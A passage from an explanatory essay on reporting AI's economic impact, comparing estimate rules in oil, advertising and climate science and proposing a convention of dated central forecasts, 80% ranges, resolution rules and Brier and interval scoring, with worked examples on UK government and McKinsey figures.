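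Five window companies had agreed to a stricter standard, under which "all or almost all" buyers must be likely to get the maximum. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What is the FTC "Up To"?* (2012) that this standard binds only those five, and that for everyone else the FTC didn't specify how many buyers must reach the maximum. The firm advised its clients to assume the stricter standard anyway, because the FTC can treat an advert as deceptive even if only a significant minority of consumers misunderstand it, as over a quarter did in the experiment.

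The rule covers sellers' claims to consumers, so it doesn't apply to a consultancy's estimate for a whole economy. It shouldn't apply to upper-bound estimates anyway. They are useful to planners because they describe outcomes that may never happen, and requiring proof that those outcomes are likely would keep the estimates out of reports.

### Likelihood words and a worst case for the climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gives its authors fixed terms for probability. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%, and "unlikely" no more than 33%. These definitions are in a published table, so an author who used "likely" to mean only "possible" would contradict it.

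David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms in 24 countries and found that people interpreted them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. People understood the terms better when the same sentence included the numbers, which adds only a few characters.

The IPCC's likelihood terms, such as "very likely", apply mainly to what the climate would do under a given path of emissions, and the IPCC didn't assign probabilities to the paths. The highest of the four main paths in its 2013 report, RCP8.5, assumed very large growth in coal use. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", so readers could mistake findings that were "very likely" under an extreme scenario for findings that were very likely overall.

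Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature in 2020 that the high-emission scenario RCP8.5 was an increasingly implausible worst case, and asked researchers to stop presenting it as the expected outcome. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that total emissions since 2005 had matched the scenario to within 1%, and that it was still the best match to mid-century under existing policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that energy forecasts already pointed to lower emissions from fossil fuels. They had the better argument about the rest of the century, since a close match over 15 years is weak evidence about coal use in 2080. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high-emission scenarios as low, but still gave no numerical probability.

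RCP8.5 remains useful for testing whether a sea wall would survive a very bad case. Neither the emissions paths nor McKinsey's midpoint scenario for 2030 has an assigned probability.

### What the better rules have in common, and where AI differs

The rules that worked best gave the possible and the expected separate names, attached a probability or at least a discount to each estimate, and gave someone the authority to reject a bad number. Separate names alone did little for the Monterey shale, where researchers and a witness before Congress called a "resource" a "reserve" and faced no penalty. Probabilities alone also do little if the people who estimate them lose work for being cautious. Enforcement without an official best estimate led shale companies to move their optimistic estimates from their filings to their slides.

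| Field | Separate classes | Probability | Who can reject a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil company filings | Yes | 90% for proved reserves | The SEC |
| Oil company presentations | No | None | Nobody in practice |
| Energy efficiency | Yes | Rarely | Regulators that set savings goals |
| Health IT in 2005 | No | None | The CBO, for budgets only |
| Advertising | No | "Likely", without a number | The FTC |
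| Climate findings | Yes | Yes, but not for emissions paths | IPCC authors and reviewers |
| AI impact estimates | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually nobody |

AI companies can report upper bounds more freely in SEC filings than oil companies can. An oil company can't include its resource potential in a filing, but SpaceX could include a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion in its prospectus.

It would be hard to copy the oil rules for AI, mainly because AI changes so fast. Technology can transform estimates of oil and gas too. US shale gas output rose almost fivefold between 2006 and 2010, according to the EIA. But the success rate of the best AI agent on real freelance projects rose more than sixteenfold in the 13 months to November 2026. An oil company can update its reserves once a year without misleading many people, whereas a yearly estimate of what AI can do may be badly out of date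 before the next one.

Engineers can also base a 90% estimate on the records of many older wells. Analysts have no comparable record of how earlier generations of AI agents spread through offices, so nobody yet knows whether their 90% estimates will be right about 90% of the time. Oil companies meter the barrels they sell, but no meter records the hours AI saves, so a regulator has little to check a claim about those hours against unless the author has specified a measurement in advance.

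## Writing an AI impact claim that can be checked later

Anyone who publishes an estimate of AI's impact can also specify how to check it. The table gives a proposed convention for this, based on what went wrong with figures such as McKinsey's 57% and the UK government's £45 billion. No regulator or newsroom has adopted the convention. The right-hand column applies it to the letting office.

| Item | What the author writes | Letting office |
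|---|---|---|
| Expected effect | A central estimate for a date, with an 80% range | 10 hours a week saved in December 2028, with an 80% chance of 5 to 15 |
| Kind of quantity | Forecast, technical potential, full-adoption value or market size | A forecast; the 60 hours is technical potential |
| Technology | The systems assumed, and their date | Software on sale in 2028; the 60 hours assumes software from 2026 |
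| Unit | Hours, tasks, jobs or money, and over what period | Hours of staff time a week |
| Adoption | Who has to be using the technology | All three staff |
| Costs | What the author has subtracted | Checking time, but not the $2,400 licence |
| Realised so far | The latest measured effect | 5 hours a week in December 2026 |
| Who gains | What the author or funder sells, or wants money for | The vendor supplied the 60-hour figure |

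The expected effect comes first because a correction to a large number may hardly change what readers expect, as happened with the note about average savings in the window advert. Putting it first is a reasonable guess, but nobody tested an advert that opened with the average.

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), a report from a budget-modelling group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, uses this order. It opens with the estimate that AI will raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, then adds that AI could substantially affect 40% of current GDP. A reporter who copies only the first sentence will have a forecast with a date but no range, so people could still argue over whether a gain of 1% confirmed it.

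Other researchers already state which period's AI systems their estimates assume. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) defines exposure as a task's automation potential "using current AI systems" and limits its scores to the systems of late 2025 and early 2026.

### Two claims rewritten

The usual short version of McKinsey's finding is "AI could automate 57% of US work hours". In these rewrites the forecast for 2030 and its range are invented for illustration, while the 2.2% and the 57% are real. The headline could be:

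> AI expected to save 6% of US work hours in 2030, up from 2% now

A report has room for the rest:

> We expect generative AI to save US workers about 6% of their hours in 2030, with an 80% chance of between 3% and 15%. Workers reported saving 2.2% in early 2026. We assume that models keep improving and more people use them at work. The forecast excludes the cost of licences and training and does not cover job losses. Separately, McKinsey, which advises companies on automation, estimated in 2025 that existing technology, some of it only in laboratories, could in principle automate 57% of work hours.

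The 2.2% comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), a quarterly survey series published by the St. Louis Fed. It was 1.6% a year earlier. If it keeps rising by the same amount each year, it will average about 4.5% in 2030. The invented 6% is higher to allow for better models.

The headline has no room for the range, so the editor should put it in the article's first sentence.

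The second claim is "AI could save the government £45 billion a year". Every sum in its rewrites except the £45 billion is invented. The headline could be:

> Ministers expect AI and online services to cut spending by £3bn a year by 2030

The report could then say:

> The government expects AI and other digital technology to reduce public spending by £3 billion a year by 2030–31, after costs and in 2026 prices, with an 80% chance that the reduction will be between £1 billion and £7 billion. It also expects to free staff time worth £6 billion a year (80% range £2 billion to £12 billion), which will not reduce spending. Both forecasts assume that departments finish two-thirds of their planned projects on time, using systems already on sale in 2026. Departments had confirmed cash savings of £0.4 billion by March 2026. The department that promotes digital government estimates that full digitisation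 of public services could bring benefits of over £45 billion a year before costs, but nobody has set a date for full digitisation.

This version keeps cash and staff time apart, so a finance minister can see which part to put in a budget.

### Agreeing in advance what will count

A forecast also needs a resolution rule, which sets out how someone will decide whether it came true. For the forecast about hours, the rule could be:

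> The result is the average of the four quarterly values for 2030 in the St. Louis Fed's series on time saved by all employed adults, as published on 1 July 2031. If the series has ended, three economists named in this report will choose the most similar survey.

The claim uses an average because a single quarter can be unusual. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share of hours assisted by AI in scientific occupations at 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10.1% in the second. Some of the rise is probably real, but a forecast for a single quarter could succeed or fail by luck. The fixed date settles which revision of the data counts. The claim includes a fallback because a survey can lose its funding or change its questions so much that the results are no longer comparable.

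The rule also has to name the series that the claim is about. The FRED Blog charts three series from the same survey: the share of people who use AI at work, the share of hours it assists and the share of hours it saves. Manifold quotes the expert panel's forecasts of 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, which are for hours assisted. Someone who checked them against hours saved would wrongly conclude that the experts had been far too optimistic.

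A detail in the rule can decide the result. In 2025 the same panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster who also works on the panel, gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the same years.

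Mayland's 2% was so low because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Fortune, 2026). Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) adds that a computer has checked the proof. The two years can't be over before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no", even though the proof already exists.

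A rule like this is fine for a question about prizes, but an author making a claim about what AI can do should choose a test that can detect the achievement when it happens.

### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score measures the error in a probability as the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the scores of the two forecasts for 2027 under the real rule and under an imaginary one that accepts a computer-checked proof.

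| Rule | Result | Mayland (2%) | Median expert (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute must accept the solution by the end of 2027 | No | 0.02² = 0.0004 | 0.10² = 0.01 |
| A computer-checked proof by the end of 2027 is enough | Yes | 0.98² = 0.96 | 0.90² = 0.81 |

Mayland would have given a higher probability under the imaginary rule, so the bottom row doesn't fairly measure his skill. It does show why nobody should score a forecast by a rule written afterwards.

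Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event correctly but only guesses on the coin tosses scores about 0.125. One who can't tell which rare events will happen but does somewhat better on the coin tosses scores about 0.10, which looks better because lower scores are better. The paper recommends reporting the Brier score together with calibration and the logarithmic score.

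Calibration alone can't identify a good forecaster. Suppose it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, as *Calibeating* (2022) points out in a similar example. An analyst who gives every AI claim a 50% chance could also be perfectly calibrated without helping readers tell which claims are more likely to come true.

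### Scoring ranges

If an analyst's 80% ranges are well calibrated, about 80% of them will contain the result. Checking this takes many forecasts. With ten ranges, a well-calibrated analyst has a 12% chance of six or fewer hits. An overconfident analyst, whose "80%" ranges each have a 60% chance of containing the result, has a 17% chance of eight or more. Ten results are therefore too few to distinguish the two reliably. With 100 independent ranges, the well-calibrated analyst will usually have between 72 and 88 hits, and the overconfident one has about a 1% chance of reaching 72.

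*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) shows the same problem with probabilities. Its simulations made forecasts bolder at the expense of calibration. With large samples, measured calibration always got worse, as it should, but with small samples it sometimes improved.

Judging an analyst's accuracy takes even more forecasts when they are about AI, because their errors tend to occur together. If models improve faster than the analyst expects, the forecasts for law, accounting and programming may all be too low, so twenty such forecasts provide much less evidence than twenty about unrelated subjects. A consultancy that publishes one headline AI estimate a year won't have a meaningful track record for decades. It could build one sooner by also publishing forecasts for the next quarter or year, on subjects such as adoption by industry, time saved and prices.

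An analyst can also get the right coverage by making the ranges enormous. The interval score, where lower is better, discourages this by adding a penalty for missing to the width of the range. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the result and the nearest end. The invented range of 3% to 15% of hours has a width of 12. If the result is 6%, it scores 12, while a narrower range of 4% to 8% scores 4. If the result is 2%, the wide range scores 12 + 10 = 22 and the narrow one scores 4 + 20 = 24. The narrow range scores better only if it contains the result or misses it by less than 0.8 percentage points.

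### What governments and researchers already do

In April 2026, the UK's Government Digital Service published a *Digital and Data Benefits framework* for officials who write business cases. The framework tells them to test their assumptions by modelling best, base and worst cases, for example with AI cutting the time for a task by 15% or by 30%. It also warns them not to count the same benefit twice.

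GDS applies some of this to its own numbers. It estimates that AI could save the civil service £6.3 billion a year, with £1.1 billion from lower costs and £5.2 billion from productivity gains. So only about 17% of the total is a potential cut in spending. Ministers never gave such a split for the £45 billion. For moving services online, GDS estimates £1.5 billion a year if 90% of use is digital, and £17 million more for each extra percentage point, so a reader who expects 80% can adjust the figure.

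GDS also makes a mistake that checking the units would have caught. It equates the £5.2 billion in productivity gains with 5.2 million working hours, which would make each hour worth £1,000. Someone probably left out "a week". At 5.2 million hours a week, an hour would be worth about £19, which is plausible for civil service pay. Global Government Forum's *UK outlines methods to quantify benefits of digital investment in government* (2026) repeated the line unchanged.

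More importantly, the guidance "does not make recommendations on how to track and monitor benefits". The Treasury sets rules for this in *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025), which covers savings of every kind and is probably the closest official model for AI claims. Departments must subtract costs from the savings they report, count each saving once and separate savings that release cash from those that don't. They can report a saving as achieved only after it has happened and they have evidence that an impartial outsider could verify. If officials recorded each business case's forecast next to the saving later confirmed under these rules, the government would gradually learn how reliable its forecasts are.

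NHS England identifies benefits that release cash and gives a confidence level with some of its estimates. For example, it puts the benefit of a cyber security programme at £135 million, with "a confidence of 60%". The percentage would be more useful if NHS England defined it, because it could mean the chance of reaching £135 million or a judgment about the quality of the evidence.

Michelle Yin argued in the IZA World of Labor piece that exposure studies should publish the range of plausible estimates instead of a single number. Mouchel and colleagues recommend that researchers state their choices, show the headline result under reasonable alternatives, and make re-estimation easy enough to do routinely. They release their own index in dated versions so that readers can recognise an old score and compare versions task by task.

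Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, also want researchers to update and validate their measures, but they point out that even updated scores are "signals, not forecasts". Better measurement of potential fills in the technology and unit rows of the convention. The expected effect at the top also requires estimates of adoption and savings.

### Objections to publishing forecasts

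A forecast about a technology that changes every few months may look more precise than it is. Not-Ship's *AI job predictions are just hunches dressed up like facts* argues that weather forecasters have physics and centuries of data, while people who predict AI's effect on jobs have no comparable baseline. An upper-bound estimate of 57% looks just as precise and rests on many of the same judgments, but a forecast at least lets people find out later how wrong those judgments were.

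In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Participants had underestimated AI progress, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the superforecasters, who had excellent records on other subjects, underestimated it most. Those errors are a good reason to make ranges for AI wider than feels natural, especially at the top, and to round central estimates. They also mean nobody should yet take the "80%" in an 80% range literally.

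A low central estimate could also leave out a severe but less likely outcome. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030. If that happened, the median economist expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 59.1%, a drop of nearly 10 million people by the paper's conversion rate. A labour ministry that read only the central forecast would miss this. The author should add a sentence giving the severe outcome, its probability and its consequences.

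Writing a checkable claim doesn't work as well for very unlikely events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a question about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of other risks. A planner can't rely on a number that changes that much with how the question is asked. It makes more sense to ask whether a plan would survive the event, and to favour measures that are useful whether or not it happens. Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026) gives worker protections and retraining as examples of such measures.

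The convention also does little to change incentives. A vendor who can advertise a $1.25 billion benefit has no reason to lead with a smaller one, and a company about to sell shares can safely publish a forecast for 2035 because nobody will check it until long after the sale. Editors, investors and budget officials can ask for a forecast for next year as well, and treat a refusal as a reason for doubt. That puts some pressure on authors who care about their reputation, but the others will keep publishing large numbers unless someone has the power to reject them.

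Many readers will ignore the range and remember one number, so the convention is to put the expected effect first and keep the maximum out of the headline. The range is still necessary for scoring the claim, and for the minority of readers who have to plan for more than the central case.
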